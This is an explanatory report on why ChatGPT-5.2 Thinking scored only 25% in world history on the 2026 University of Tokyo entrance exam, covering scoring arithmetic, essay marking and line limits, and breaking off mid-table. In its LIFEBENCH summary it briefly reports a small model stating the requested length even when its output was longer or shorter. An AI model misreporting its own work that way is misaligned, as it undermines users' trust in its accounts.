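# ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking's low mark in world history on the 2026 University of Tokyo entrance exam

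## What was tested, and how did the world history mark compare with the others?

The University of Tokyo, Japan's most prestigious university, selects most of its undergraduates by a written entrance exam. On 27 April 2026 the Tokyo company LifePrompt reported that ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, a language model from the American developer OpenAI, had scored higher on that year's exam than any applicant who got in. But in world history, where candidates write essays about long stretches of the past, the model earned 25% of the points, far below its other marks. A rival model from Google earned 80% on the same paper.

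LifePrompt helps other businesses adopt AI. Its head, Satoshi Endo, started it in 2023, two years after taking an engineering degree at the University of Tokyo. In *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力*, a set of slides for a Tokyo government meeting on education, Endo (2025) listed five earlier tests of AI on entrance exams, the first from July 2023. He explained that the exams were chosen as a yardstick because most Japanese people know them. On the same slide, he announced an age in which anyone can cheaply hire a mind of University of Tokyo standard. High scores help the company sell its services, so there is some reason to believe it when it reports a low one, such as the 25% in world history.

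Kawaijuku, one of Japan's leading prep schools for university entrance exams, marked the written answers.

### The exam

Applicants first take the Common Test, a national multiple-choice exam held each January. About 464,000 people sat it in 2026, according to *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026), a review of the results by the education publisher Obunsha. The second-stage exam is the university's own and consists largely of written answers. The university scales the Common Test's 1,000 points down to 110 and adds 440 for the second stage, for a total of 550. The University of Tokyo (2025) gave this formula with its 2025 results, and AcademicJobs' *Breaking Down UTokyo's 2026 General Selection Announcement* reports the same 440 and 550 for 2026.

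Each applicant chooses one of six tracks, three in the humanities and social sciences and three in the natural sciences. Natural Sciences III, the route to medicine, is the hardest to enter. According to the University of Tokyo's list of exam subjects, applicants in the humanities tracks have 120 points of Japanese, 80 of mathematics, 120 of a foreign language, and 120 of history and geography. They choose two subjects from world history, Japanese history and geography, worth 60 points each. Applicants in the science tracks take no history at this stage. They have 120 points of mathematics, 120 of science, 120 of a foreign language and 80 of Japanese.

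Only the humanities total can include world history essays. ChatGPT's best-known result, beating the top medical applicant by 50 points, was on the science total and therefore didn't involve those essays.

### How LifePrompt ran the test

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 in three versions. The article *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* describes Pro as the version for high accuracy, Thinking for multi-step tasks such as coding and planning, and Instant for lighter work. Thinking is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate text before answering. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, OpenAI described the series as its most capable for "professional knowledge work" and listed image perception among the improvements.

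LifePrompt also tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Both were slightly behind their makers' newest versions by the time of the second-stage exam on 25 and 26 February. Nagase's *2026年東大二次試験、最新AIが理三合格レベルを突破、9割に迫る* (2026), a press release on a separate test by the prep school Toshin, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 alongside the same GPT-5.2. The Gemini model that beat ChatGPT in world history was therefore older than the one available to Toshin a few days after the exam.

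In January LifePrompt had ChatGPT answer that year's Common Test questions. It scored 97% across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026). For the second stage, the company scanned the question papers and entered them as images, according to Japan Forward's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams*. The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago*, the transcript of a Korean current affairs programme, adds that the company blocked internet searches so that ChatGPT had to answer from what it had learned in training. Kawaijuku's instructors then marked the written answers. LifePrompt added the Common Test results, as Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* reports, and compared the totals with the highest scores the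 university had announced for successful applicants.

The press accounts leave out several details needed to judge an essay mark: the instructions given with the images, how LifePrompt told the models the maximum number of lines an answer could fill, how many times each model answered each paper, and how many instructors marked each answer. Some of the instructors had also marked the previous year's AI answers and compared the two sets, so the marking was probably not blind.

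The sources for the subject marks are less direct than those for the totals. The business newspaper Nikkei published the subject marks on 27 April, from a joint study with LifePrompt and Kawaijuku. The fullest account in English is a Korean newspaper's summary of that article, The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. Gemini's and Claude's history marks are therefore second-hand, as is the graders' comment that ChatGPT's world history answers showed knowledge but had weak logical connections. The numbers should still be accurate, but the wording may differ from the original.

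### The scores

| | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 | Top successful applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities total (of 550) | 452 | above ChatGPT's; figure not reported | above the pass mark | 434 |
| Sciences total (of 550) | 503 | 496 | above the pass mark | 453 |
| Mathematics | full marks, humanities and sciences | full marks in three papers, counting Kyoto University's | not reported | not reported |
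| English | about 90% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Physics | over 90% | not reported | full marks | not reported |
| World history | 25% | 80% | not reported | not reported |
| Japanese history | weak; figure not reported | 70% | highest of the three; figure not reported | not reported |

ChatGPT's totals are the best-supported numbers here, since Japan Forward, Kyodo News and Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026), which carries the Yomiuri newspaper's report, all give the same ones. The totals would also have been the highest in 2025. According to University of Tokyo figures, that year's best successful applicant scored 473 in Natural Sciences III, where the average among those admitted was 395, and the best in the humanities tracks scored just under 439. LifePrompt found the same pattern with the exams of Kyoto University,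 the country's other leading university. ChatGPT scored 771 for the Faculty of Law, compared with 734 for the top applicant, and 1,176 for the Faculty of Medicine, compared with 1,098.

ChatGPT's score on the science mathematics paper rose from 38 of 120 points in LifePrompt's 2025 test to all 120 in 2026. Applicants have to write out their reasoning in that paper. According to The Asia Business Daily, the instructors praised ChatGPT's reasoning as very close to a model answer, whereas a year earlier it had lost marks for faulty and thin explanations. The world history result is therefore hard to attribute to a general inability to write long answers that a Kawaijuku instructor will accept. Gemini scored 80% on the history paper, so the paper was not beyond the models of the time either. Gemini finished 7 points behind ChatGPT in the sciences and ahead of it in the humanities.

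Claude is the least documented of the three models. It passed in every track, including Natural Sciences III, and had the best mark in Japanese history, so it scored at least 70% there. The press accounts do not give its world history mark, which would be useful to compare with the other two models' 25% and 80%.

### How much the world history mark cost

Accounts differ on what the 25% covers. Kyodo News gives it for "essay-style questions in subjects like World History", and Tokyo Weekender for "essay-based history questions". Read literally, these could mean the essays alone, or essays from more than one history paper. The Asia Business Daily, following Nikkei, gives 25% as the score for world history as a subject, compared with Gemini's 80%. This version is more specific, and Nikkei is the newspaper closest to the study. The whole world history paper, including short answers, is worth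 60 points, so a score of 25% would be 15 points.

ChatGPT's humanities total of 452 was 98 points short of full marks. If world history was one of the two history and geography subjects in that total, it accounts for 45 of the lost points, or 46%, although it carries only 11% of the available points. In that case, ChatGPT would have scored 485 with Gemini's world history mark of 48 out of 60.

None of the accounts names the two subjects that LifePrompt counted. World history and Japanese history are the only two for which they report marks, so the natural guess is that LifePrompt counted those. The other scores allow a rough check of this guess.

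The science total, on which ChatGPT lost 46 points, gives an idea of how it did in Japanese. It lost none in mathematics, about 12 in English, where it scored 90%, and about 3 on the Common Test, based on its 97% in January. That leaves 31 lost points for Japanese and the sciences together. ChatGPT scored over 90% in physics and chemistry, so if those were its two sciences, it lost at most 12 points in them. It then lost at least 19 of the 80 points in Japanese, for a score of about 76% at best.

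In the humanities total, subtracting the same losses for English and the Common Test leaves 83 of the 98 lost points to explain. If world history accounts for 45 of them, 38 remain for Japanese and the second history or geography subject. Japanese is a 120-point paper in these tracks, so a mark of 76% would lose 29 points. That leaves only 9 lost points for the second subject, a mark of about 85%. Such a mark would be odd for Japanese history, because the Asia Business Daily names it along with world history as a weakness of ChatGPT's, and Gemini, the stronger model in the humanities, earned 70% in it.

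Part of the natural guess may therefore be wrong, but the inputs are too imprecise to tell which part. ChatGPT may have done better on the humanities version of the Japanese paper, which has an extra passage. The second subject may have been geography. The 25% may cover only the essays, in which case the short answers would bring the loss below 45 points. Or LifePrompt may have counted Japanese history and geography in the total and left out world history. In that case, the same calculation gives ChatGPT between 55% and 70% on the two counted subjects combined, which fits rather well with the description of the model as weak in history.

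The 46% share therefore holds only if the total included world history. If it didn't, world history accounts for none of the 98 points ChatGPT lost, but the 452 also leaves out the model's worst known result. Replacing an average mark from the other two subjects with the 15 points for world history would lower the total to between 425 and 434. The top human applicant in the humanities scored 434.

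## What do the University of Tokyo's world history essays ask for, and how are they marked?

The world history paper has three questions. Question 1 calls for a long essay, question 2 for several shorter ones, and question 3 for names. This format is long-standing, so the 2026 paper that ChatGPT sat probably had it too, although topics and answer lengths vary from year to year. The 2024 paper is a useful example because the university has explained what each question was meant to test.

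### The 2024 paper

The University of Tokyo explains its world history questions in a short statement of intent, *「地理歴史（世界史）」の出題の意図*. The statement is undated, but the textbook publisher Teikoku Shoin (2024) places the statement's opening question in the 2024 exam.

Question 1 began with part of a 1964 speech by UN Secretary-General U Thant at the launch of the UN Conference on Trade and Development. Candidates wrote two answers. The first was about what U Thant had called the political liberation of peoples, and what it had amounted to in practice. The examiners wanted specific evidence from the 1960s that the new states of Asia and Africa struggled after independence, and they supplied four terms as a guide. The second was about how the North-South problem, the gap in wealth between industrial and developing countries, arose and how people had tried to solve it. The university hoped that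 candidates would add historical detail to U Thant's remarks on developing regions and explain how the world economy was structured.

Question 2 approached history through books. Two parts concerned books that took shape slowly, or survived upheavals before reaching later generations, so their stories reflect the long history of a religion or a people. Another part was about authorities that used books to control society. A candidate who had revised one period or region at a time would have had to combine material from several periods or regions.

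Question 3 had ten items on conquest, rule and resistance, each answered with a name or term. The answers included Goguryeo, an ancient kingdom in Korea and Manchuria; Ivan III of Russia; sati, the Hindu practice of widow burning; and the Mexican revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

The university published answers only to question 3. Its statement doesn't include a model answer for the essays or a list of the points that earn marks.

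### How much fits in the line limit

Candidates write on a sheet with 30 squares to a line, and each character or punctuation mark takes up one square. The long essay often has a limit of 20 lines, which allows 600 characters, or roughly 250 words of English. Starting a new paragraph leaves the rest of the previous line empty, but that line still counts, so a 590-character answer in several short paragraphs can run past 20 lines.

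Kyushu University, a national university in southern Japan, does publish model answers to its essays. Its *令和８年度一般選抜（前期日程） 歴史総合・世界史探究 標準解答例* (2026) contains a 591-character answer to a 30-point essay question on British trade and empire, which shows how dense an answer of this size has to be. It would take up 20 lines on the University of Tokyo's answer sheet, leaving nine squares empty.

Its seven sentences cover the following:

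- the Navigation Acts and three wars against the Dutch
- trading posts in India, and the fashion for Asian goods that they fed
- sugar and tobacco colonies, the slave trade and the triangular trade across the Atlantic
- more than a century of intermittent war with France, which Britain paid for by borrowing
- victory in the Seven Years' War
- the damage to Africa and the colonies

Most of these get one to four lines. The answer has no introduction or closing summary. It starts with Britain building colonies in the 17th century and ends with the colonies' underdevelopment.

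### How the essays differ from a summary of a period

Teikoku Shoin's review of 2024 entrance exams describes questions on slavery and its aftermath from several Japanese universities. Two of them tested the same knowledge in different ways. Both involved sharecropping, the system under which many formerly enslaved people in the American South farmed a landowner's fields for a share of the crop. Takasaki City University of Economics asked candidates for the term, while Nagoya University asked them to explain the system in at most 60 characters.

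Longer questions at other universities required an argument. Osaka University's School of Foreign Studies asked for about 300 characters on how the situation of Black Americans had changed over time. Hitotsubashi University asked students to assess emancipation and the policies that followed it in up to 400 characters, from the viewpoint of the freed people, Black communities and African countries rather than that of the people who had freed them.

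A correct definition of sharecropping would earn little at Hitotsubashi unless the candidate used it to support a judgement about emancipation from the required viewpoint. For example, the candidate could add that the old owners kept the land, so freed people remained economically dependent on them.

The University of Tokyo's 2024 question on political liberation also ruled out a general account by limiting answers to what happened after independence in Asia and Africa in the 1960s. An accurate history of decolonisation from India's independence in 1947 to the wave of African independence in 1960 would mostly miss the question. On the Congo, for example, a candidate could report that it became independent from Belgium in 1960 and that fighting then broke out. A better answer would explain that an army mutiny, Cold War rivalry and a breakaway province backed by Belgium quickly undermined the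 new government, so formal independence brought little control over the country.

The examiners provided four terms, so candidates know some of what to include, but they still have to work out how each term relates to the question.

Kyushu's model answer has several such links. The first half describes trade and the second describes war and empire. They would be two separate lists without the sentence between them, which explains that the large profits European countries made from trade set them against each other. Another link explains that Britain kept winning because it could raise plenty of money for war by issuing government bonds. Each link takes less than a line or two of the answer sheet, so a candidate who leaves them out has usually chosen to use the space for something else or hasn't seen the connection.

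The University of Tokyo describes these skills more explicitly in *「地理歴史（日本史）」の出題の意図*, its statement on the Japanese history paper, on which ChatGPT also did poorly. The examiners look for candidates who have related facts to each other rather than memorising them separately, and who can combine what they know with information in the question and set out the result in logical prose. They want to measure how well candidates understand why and how things happened.

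One question in that paper dealt with the restrictions on foreign contact that the shogunate, Japan's military government, imposed in the 1630s. The examiners expected candidates to notice from the question text that the shogunate had tried to keep Portuguese trade going while tightening its control, and then changed course after the Shimabara-Amakusa uprising. Candidates also had to notice that it wanted regional lords to know about the ban on Portuguese ships, in case any still approached the coast. A standard textbook account of how Japan closed itself off would contain much of the background but could miss these points.

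The world history statement has no such list of skills, but according to its comments on question 1, students similarly had to give specific evidence, use the speech, and explain how the world economy was structured.

### How graders turn an essay into points

The university does not publish its marking scheme, so Kawaijuku and its competitors write their own, which they also need for their mock exams. Such a scheme usually divides a model answer into small items worth a point or two each. These items are either facts or logical connections, such as a cause, a contrast or a change over time. The grader adds up the points for the items the candidate covered and may deduct points for factual errors, missing terms or excess length.

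The scheme below uses the 2024 question on the North-South problem to illustrate how this works. It doesn't come from the university or a prep school, and it assumes that the answer is worth 10 points.

| What the candidate has to write | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Colonies depended on exporting a few crops or minerals | Fact | 1 |
| They imported manufactured goods from industrial countries | Fact | 1 |
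| Most colonies in Asia and Africa became independent after the Second World War | Fact | 1 |
| Developing countries used the 1964 conference to seek better terms for their exports | Fact | 1 |
| The dependence on a few exports continued after independence | Connection (continuity) | 2 |
| Those exports lost value compared with manufactured goods, which kept the new states poor | Connection (cause) | 2 |
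| The developing countries' demands were a response to this weakness in their trade | Connection (problem and remedy) | 2 |

Raúl Prebisch, the economist who first headed the UN conference, had made the explanation based on export prices well known. Economists have argued over it since, and a real marking scheme would probably accept other causes.

Here is an answer, shortened and in English, that contains all the facts:

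> Colonies exported a few crops and minerals and imported manufactured goods. After the Second World War, most colonies in Asia and Africa became independent. The North-South problem is the difference in wealth between the industrial North and the developing South. In 1964 the UN Conference on Trade and Development opened. Developing countries asked for lower tariffs on their exports.

The answer earns 4 points out of 10. Every sentence is correct and on topic, but it doesn't explain why the former colonies were still poor in 1964 or why they thought lower tariffs would help. The definition in the third sentence earns nothing because the question already assumes it.

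The next answer is about the same length:

> Colonies exported a few crops and minerals and imported manufactured goods. Most colonies in Asia and Africa became independent after the Second World War but still relied on the same exports. The prices of these exports fell compared with those of manufactured goods, so the new states stayed poor. At the UN conference in 1964, they therefore asked for lower tariffs and stable prices for their exports.

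This answer earns all 10 points. It has hardly any more information than the other one, and most of the difference comes from the words "still", "because" and "therefore" and the claims that go with them.

The mark depends heavily on how the grader weights facts against connections. With 7 points for facts and 3 for connections, the first answer would earn 70% instead of 40%. A strict grader might credit a fact only where it helps to explain something, in which case the same answer could earn close to nothing. The press accounts of LifePrompt's test do not include the marking scheme that Kawaijuku's instructors used, so their weighting is unknown.

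### What a mark of 25% could consist of

It is hard to say how low 25% is by human standards because the university's published results for successful applicants give total scores, not marks for each subject. Even if it published subject marks, they would reflect its own examiners' marking scheme, not Kawaijuku's.

Most of ChatGPT's points may have come from the short answers. If the 2026 paper had ten of them, as in 2024, and each was worth 1 point, the essays were worth the other 50 points. ChatGPT scored 97% on the Common Test, so it should have been able to give nearly all of the names that the short answers ask for, earning about 10 points. If its mark for the whole paper was 15 out of 60, it would have earned only about 5 of the 50 essay points, or 10%.

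If the short answers were worth 2 points each, ten correct answers would earn 20 points, more than ChatGPT's total for the paper. ChatGPT would therefore have had to get at least three wrong, even if its essays earned nothing. That seems unlikely for this model, though it might have misread some of the scanned questions.

The 25% may instead cover only the essays, as Kyodo News's wording suggests. That would be less extreme, but still below the 40% that the illustrative scheme gives an answer with all the right facts and no connections. Connections would have to carry three quarters of the points for their absence alone to reduce an otherwise complete answer to 25%. If the essays earned only 10%, connections would have to carry nine tenths. Unless Kawaijuku weighted connections that heavily, ChatGPT must also have lost points in other ways, such as choosing facts that didn't fit the question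 or exceeding the line limit.

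## What did the graders say was wrong with the answers?

The Kawaijuku instructors judged that ChatGPT's world history answers showed "knowledge but weak logical connections", and they took points off some answers for exceeding the required length. These two remarks are their only published criticism of the history answers, and both come from The Asia Business Daily's summary of the Nikkei article. None of the press accounts quotes from the answers, so readers can't check either remark against the text.

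Only the first remark is explicitly about world history. The remark about length comes right after the world history mark, but the same paragraph also mentions ChatGPT's trouble with Japanese and with history in general. Its position makes world history the most likely subject for the overlong answers, but some or all of them could have been in another subject.

The newspaper presents the weak connections as the reason for the 25% and the length deductions as additional. That could reflect which fault the graders thought lost more marks, or just how a reporter summarised someone else's article.

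The exact words can't be relied on much either, because they are a second-hand translation. "Weak" might originally have meant that the connections were missing or that they were unconvincing. At least one other quotation about this test seems to have picked up an error as it was passed on. In Asia News Network's version of the Yomiuri report, a LifePrompt official says that ChatGPT was not even within range of passing "last year". But according to Kyodo News, the model that LifePrompt tested in 2025 passed, and the failure was in 2024.

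The accounts include no comments on Gemini's history answers, which the same prep school's instructors gave 80%. Comments on what Gemini did better would have shown what the instructors were looking for. According to The Asia Business Daily, Nikkei explained the difference by saying that each model has different strengths depending on its training data and characteristics, which would be true of almost any difference between two models.

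### Comments that may not come from the graders

A few days later, the current affairs programme of The Asia Business Daily gave a longer list of faults. It said ChatGPT was weak at selecting and organising information, constructing sentences and understanding what the questions required. The programme attributed the last weakness partly to the number of tricky questions.

It gave no source for any of this. The list may come from the graders or from LifePrompt, but it would also fit most weak history essays, so a reporter could have written it from the mark alone. If it does come from the graders, it adds something important, because an essay can be well connected and still answer a different question from the one on the paper.

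Another comment concerns language rather than history. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) reports that LifePrompt's head, Satoshi Endo, said AI was still not good enough at handling information in Japanese when writing essays. The article doesn't quote him or give the time or place of the comment. It is also careless elsewhere, reporting that all three models beat every human applicant, while The Asia Business Daily says only that Claude exceeded the passing thresholds.

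Kyodo News quoted Endo in April as saying that companies should adopt AI with the next 10 to 20 years in mind, but that remark was not about what was wrong with the answers.

The comment on Japanese probably dates from January, when LifePrompt released its Common Test results. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reported that Japanese was the model's worst subject, at 90%. IntelliNews, citing Kyodo, took this as a sign that ChatGPT still struggled to organise and synthesise complex Japanese text. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT achieves perfect scores in Japan university exams* also blamed complex text. Neither IntelliNews nor Digital Watch mentions Endo, but both use wording close to what Gizchina attributes to him.

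If that is where the comment comes from, it has little to do with writing essays. In the Common Test's Japanese paper, candidates read essays and answer multiple-choice questions about them. Someone may have turned a remark about reading essays into one about writing them.

Poor Japanese would not explain a mark of 25%. ChatGPT's 90% on the Common Test is low only compared with its other results on that test. Its written mathematics answers, presumably also in Japanese, earned full marks and praise from Kawaijuku's instructors.

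### What weak logical connections can look like

The list-like answer in the previous section earned 4 points out of 10 because it made hardly any connections between ideas. ChatGPT seldom writes essays that way. It tends to use plenty of phrases such as "however" and "as a result", so the more likely fault is that it uses such a phrase without explaining the connection.

The following answer shows what that might look like. It is a constructed example, not ChatGPT's text, and it answers the same 2024 question on the North-South problem:

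> Under colonial rule, Asia and Africa exported a few crops and minerals and imported manufactured goods from industrial countries, which greatly influenced their later development. After the Second World War, most colonies became independent. However, they faced various economic difficulties, and as a result the North-South problem became serious. Against this background, developing countries sought better terms for their exports at the UN Conference on Trade and Development in 1964.

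The answer reads smoothly and contains all four facts in the illustrative marking scheme, so it earns 4 points. It also has a phrase in each place where the scheme gives 2 points for a connection. A strict grader would give nothing for any of them:

| Phrase in the answer | What it fails to explain | A replacement that would earn 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| "which greatly influenced their later development" | What carried over after independence | "and their mines, plantations and railways went on serving the same exports after independence" |
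| "they faced various economic difficulties, and as a result" | Why the new states stayed poor | "the prices of these exports fell compared with those of manufactured goods, which kept the new states poor, and" |
| "Against this background" | Why the countries wanted better terms for exports in particular | "To make up for these falling export earnings" |

Here is the second constructed answer, with the replacements in place and the sentences adjusted to fit:

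> Under colonial rule, Asia and Africa exported a few crops and minerals and imported manufactured goods from industrial countries. After the Second World War, most colonies became independent, but their mines, plantations and railways still produced and carried the same exports. These exports fell in price relative to manufactured goods, which kept the new states poor. To make up for the falling earnings, developing countries sought better terms for their exports at the UN Conference on Trade and Development in 1964.

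This version earns all 10 points with the same four facts. A more generous grader might give the first answer a point or two because "against this background" at least places the conference after the problem, but that answer would still score far lower.

One way to spot an empty connection is to check whether it would fit an essay on another subject. "They faced various economic difficulties" would fit Britain in 1945 or Russia in 1991 equally well, while "The prices of these exports fell compared with those of manufactured goods" would be wrong in most other essays.

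A connection can also be specific and false. If the answer had claimed that the new states were poor because they had become independent, the claim would have been clear, but it would have ignored that the colonies already depended on a few exports. That would be a mistake about history, whereas a vague connection may come from careless writing by someone who knows the cause. The graders' published remark could refer to either kind, so it isn't enough to show that ChatGPT misunderstood the events.

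The two criticisms may be related, since an essay full of empty connecting phrases is more likely to run over its length limit.

### Could these faults reduce the mark to 15 points?

If the ten short answers were worth 1 point each and ChatGPT got them all right, its essays earned 5 of the remaining 50 points. The table below shows whether the graders' two criticisms could explain such a low mark.

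It assumes that the long essay was worth 20 points and the shorter ones 30 points in total. Facts carry 40% of the essay points and connections 60%, as in the illustrative marking scheme. It also assumes a very harsh length penalty that leaves the long essay with no points.

| Faults in the essays | Long essay (of 20) | Shorter essays (of 30) | All essays (of 50) | Whole paper (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
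| Long essay rejected for length, everything else right | 0 | 30 | 30 (60%) | 40 (67%) |
| All facts present, no connections | 8 | 12 | 20 (40%) | 30 (50%) |
| No connections, and long essay rejected | 0 | 12 | 12 (24%) | 22 (37%) |
| No connections, and half the facts don't fit the question | 4 | 6 | 10 (20%) | 20 (33%) |
| All three faults | 0 | 6 | 6 (12%) | 16 (27%) |

Weak connections take off more points than length here, 30 compared with 20, but neither fault alone brings the mark for the whole paper close to 15. Together they leave it at 22, and it falls to 16 only when the third fault, facts that don't fit the question, is added.

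That third fault is compatible with the graders' remark that ChatGPT had knowledge, because an essay can be full of correct information that earns no points. The broadcast's unsourced comments about selecting information and understanding the question describe this problem. The calculation makes those comments somewhat more believable, but it doesn't show that they came from the graders.

The result is different if the 25% covers only the essays, as Kyodo News's wording suggests. The score would then be 12.5 out of 50, close to the 12 in the table for a set of answers with no connections and a rejected long essay, so the two published criticisms would be enough to explain it. The match is partly luck, since the weights are invented. If facts carried half the points, the same faults would leave 15 out of 50, or 30%.

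Rejecting the long essay would also be harsher than the "point deductions" that The Asia Business Daily reports, which sound more like a few points off than a zero. If the penalty was smaller, other faults would have to account for more of the lost points.

If each short answer was worth 1.5 points, ten correct ones would account for all 15 points, and the essays would have earned nothing. Instructors who thought the essays showed knowledge would be unlikely to give them zero unless they rejected them for length or credited facts only as part of an explanation. Weak connections could explain the mark on their own only in the second case.

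The remark about knowledge also doesn't fit well with a common explanation for AI's success in exams, since ChatGPT apparently had much of the knowledge for the world history essays and still did badly. Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, gave that explanation to Kyodo News, saying that high scores were natural because AI is so good at absorbing existing data. He suggested rethinking exams that focus on retaining knowledge and calculating.

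### Why did the graders praise the model's mathematics?

The instructors who criticised ChatGPT's logic in world history highly praised its work in mathematics. Those who had marked AI answers in both years also said the written arguments had "improved significantly compared to last year", according to The Asia Business Daily.

The comment about improvement is consistent with a poor history mark. It compares this year's answers with last year's, and an essay can improve a lot and still be bad. The newspaper doesn't limit the comment to history or to ChatGPT, and follows it with an example from mathematics.

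ChatGPT's fault in history in 2026 resembled the thin explanations that had cost it marks in mathematics a year earlier. In both subjects, the steps between one statement and the next weren't good enough. By 2026 ChatGPT no longer had this problem in mathematics but still had it in history, perhaps because the two subjects need different kinds of steps.

A simple proof shows that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. The expression equals *n*(*n* + 1), the product of two consecutive whole numbers. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, and a product with an even factor is even, so *n*² + *n* is even. Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion, and can check each step without knowing anything else about numbers.

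Zambia, for example, depended on copper exports, the price of copper collapsed in the mid-1970s, and the government borrowed heavily. These facts don't prove that the price collapse caused the borrowing, because Zambia was also paying more for oil and had committed itself to buying a majority share in its copper mines. To justify a "therefore" before the last fact, a historian would have to show how much of the government's income came from copper and explain why the other causes mattered less.

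Unlike a proof, a historical explanation therefore requires the writer to judge which of several real causes to include and how strongly to state the connection. Another historian could reasonably choose differently.

A mathematics question also specifies what to prove or find, and an answer that gets there by valid steps is complete. For a history question about how the North-South problem arose, the candidate has to work out what counts as enough explanation. An extra step in a proof usually does no harm, but in a 600-character essay each additional fact leaves less space for others.

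A reasoning model can probably also check its mathematics more easily than its history answers. It can test a formula on a few numbers or solve the problem a second way, and a mistake will often produce a contradiction. A vague sentence about "various economic difficulties" doesn't contradict anything, so the model could reread its draft several times without finding a reason to change it.

The graders' two judgements are compatible, since being good at proofs doesn't guarantee being good at historical explanation. But the difference between the subjects can't fully explain ChatGPT's low mark, because Gemini also earned full marks in mathematics and scored 80% in world history.

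## How much of the loss could come from writing past the line limit?

The Kawaijuku instructors took points off some of ChatGPT's answers for length, but the press accounts don't include the number of points or how far the answers ran over the limit. If the instructors followed one of the milder rules for overlong answers, length probably accounts for no more than about a sixth of the 45 points that ChatGPT lost in world history. It could explain most of the loss only if the instructors refused to mark almost all of the essays.

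### Why a language model may write too much

Candidates in the exam hall write on a grid and can see when they are running out of squares. A language model has no grid and writes in tokens, which are common chunks of text. In Japanese, a token may be a word of two or three characters, a single character or, for a rare character, only part of one. Two essays with the same number of tokens can therefore differ by dozens of characters, so the model has to count the characters separately to measure the length of its answer.

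A reasoning model can write a draft in its intermediate text, count its length and cut it to fit. Nagase, the company behind the prep school Toshin, reported that the models in its own test took one or two minutes over the history papers, compared with almost 20 for mathematics. That is long enough to count a draft, but the models probably checked and revised much less than they did in mathematics.

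The limit may also have been unclear. A reader has to know that each line has 30 squares to work out that "within 20 lines" means 600 characters. Japanese manuscript paper traditionally has 20 squares to a line, and word-processed pages often have 40 characters. An answer planned for 40-character lines would be 800 characters long and run almost seven lines over. An answer planned for 20-character lines would be within the limit at 400 characters, but it would leave out material that could earn points while a third of the space stayed empty.

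Applicants and prep schools know the 30-character line well, so ChatGPT may have learned it in training. It couldn't look it up, because LifePrompt had blocked internet searches.

### What LifePrompt and Toshin told the models

Japan Forward reports that LifePrompt entered the questions as scanned images, but no press account says what LifePrompt told the models about length. It may have explained how long a line is, converted the limits to characters, or given no guidance beyond the images. If ChatGPT exceeded a limit given in characters, the error was the model's, but if it was given only a number of lines, LifePrompt's method may have contributed.

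Toshin's staff typed out the text of the questions and used images only for figures and tables, so a model couldn't misread a limit on a scanned page. Where a question gave no character limit, they multiplied the number of lines on the answer sheet by 30 and gave the models the result. A 20-line essay would have a limit of 600 characters.

All three models Toshin tested, including GPT-5.2, scored at least 80% on the whole exam. This doesn't show how much the clearer limit helped, since Toshin also used its own marking scheme.

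### How well models keep to a stated length

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 models follow length instructions. Its 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, involved answering questions, summarising, reasoning or creative writing. The paper combined each task with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words in English or characters in Chinese, and set each length as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum, which made 10,800 combinations.

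When the target was an exact length, a model scored 100 for hitting it and less the further it missed. If *d* is the error as a fraction of the target, the score was 100 × e^(−2*d*) for text that was too long and 100 × e^(−5*d*) for text that was too short. With a target of 600 characters, an answer of 750 would score 61 and an answer of 450 would score 29.

Most models did poorly at this, with 23 of the 26 averaging below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did best with 75. Its average error was 13%, compared with 31% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. In a 600-character essay, those errors would be 78 and 186 characters, or about three and six lines.

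The models did much better when the instruction said "at most", which is closer to the exam's rule. Nineteen of them scored above 90, including o3-mini with 99.5, GPT-4o with 97.0 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 96.1. OpenAI's o1-mini was slightly lower, at 89.7. These averages overstate how well the models keep to a limit, because they include limits of several thousand words, and many of the models had trouble writing that much at all.

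The exam is also harder than an "at most" limit suggests, because a 300-character answer meets a 600-character limit but has room for only about half the material that earns points. Candidates therefore try to finish just under the limit, and a model that does the same with a 13% error in length will sometimes go over.

Nearly all the models followed length instructions less well in Chinese than in English, and most tended to write too much when the instructions were in Chinese. The experiment didn't include Japanese, but the same tendency is plausible there because Japanese shares many characters with Chinese and also has no spaces between words.

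Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to give the length of their own output. The models tended to overshoot short targets and undercount the result. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested length even when its text was longer or shorter. The researchers then read the intermediate text of a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that it drafted, counted and revised. This helped somewhat with short targets but not with long ones.

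All of these models are older than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which probably follows a clear limit at least as well as o3-mini did. So if ChatGPT went far over the line limit, the cause is more likely to be a misunderstanding about the length of a line than an inability to count.

### What an overlong answer costs

Graders can ignore everything past the limit, deduct points, or give the answer no marks at all. Kawaijuku hasn't published the rule its instructors used. Two private universities in Tokyo have rules that resemble the first and last options, but they concern writing outside the answer space rather than the number of characters. Chuo University told candidates in its 2026 world history paper for the Faculty of Letters that anything outside the answer box was void. Waseda University warned in its law school's world history paper, *2025年度 一般選抜法学部 世界史（問題）* (2025), that it might not mark an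 answer sheet at all if there was writing outside the set fields.

Suppose ChatGPT wrote 750 characters for a 600-character question worth 20 points, and the answer would earn 14 points if length didn't matter, with 8 for facts and 6 for logical connections. The sizes of the deductions below are invented.

| Rule | Mark (of 20) |
|---|---|
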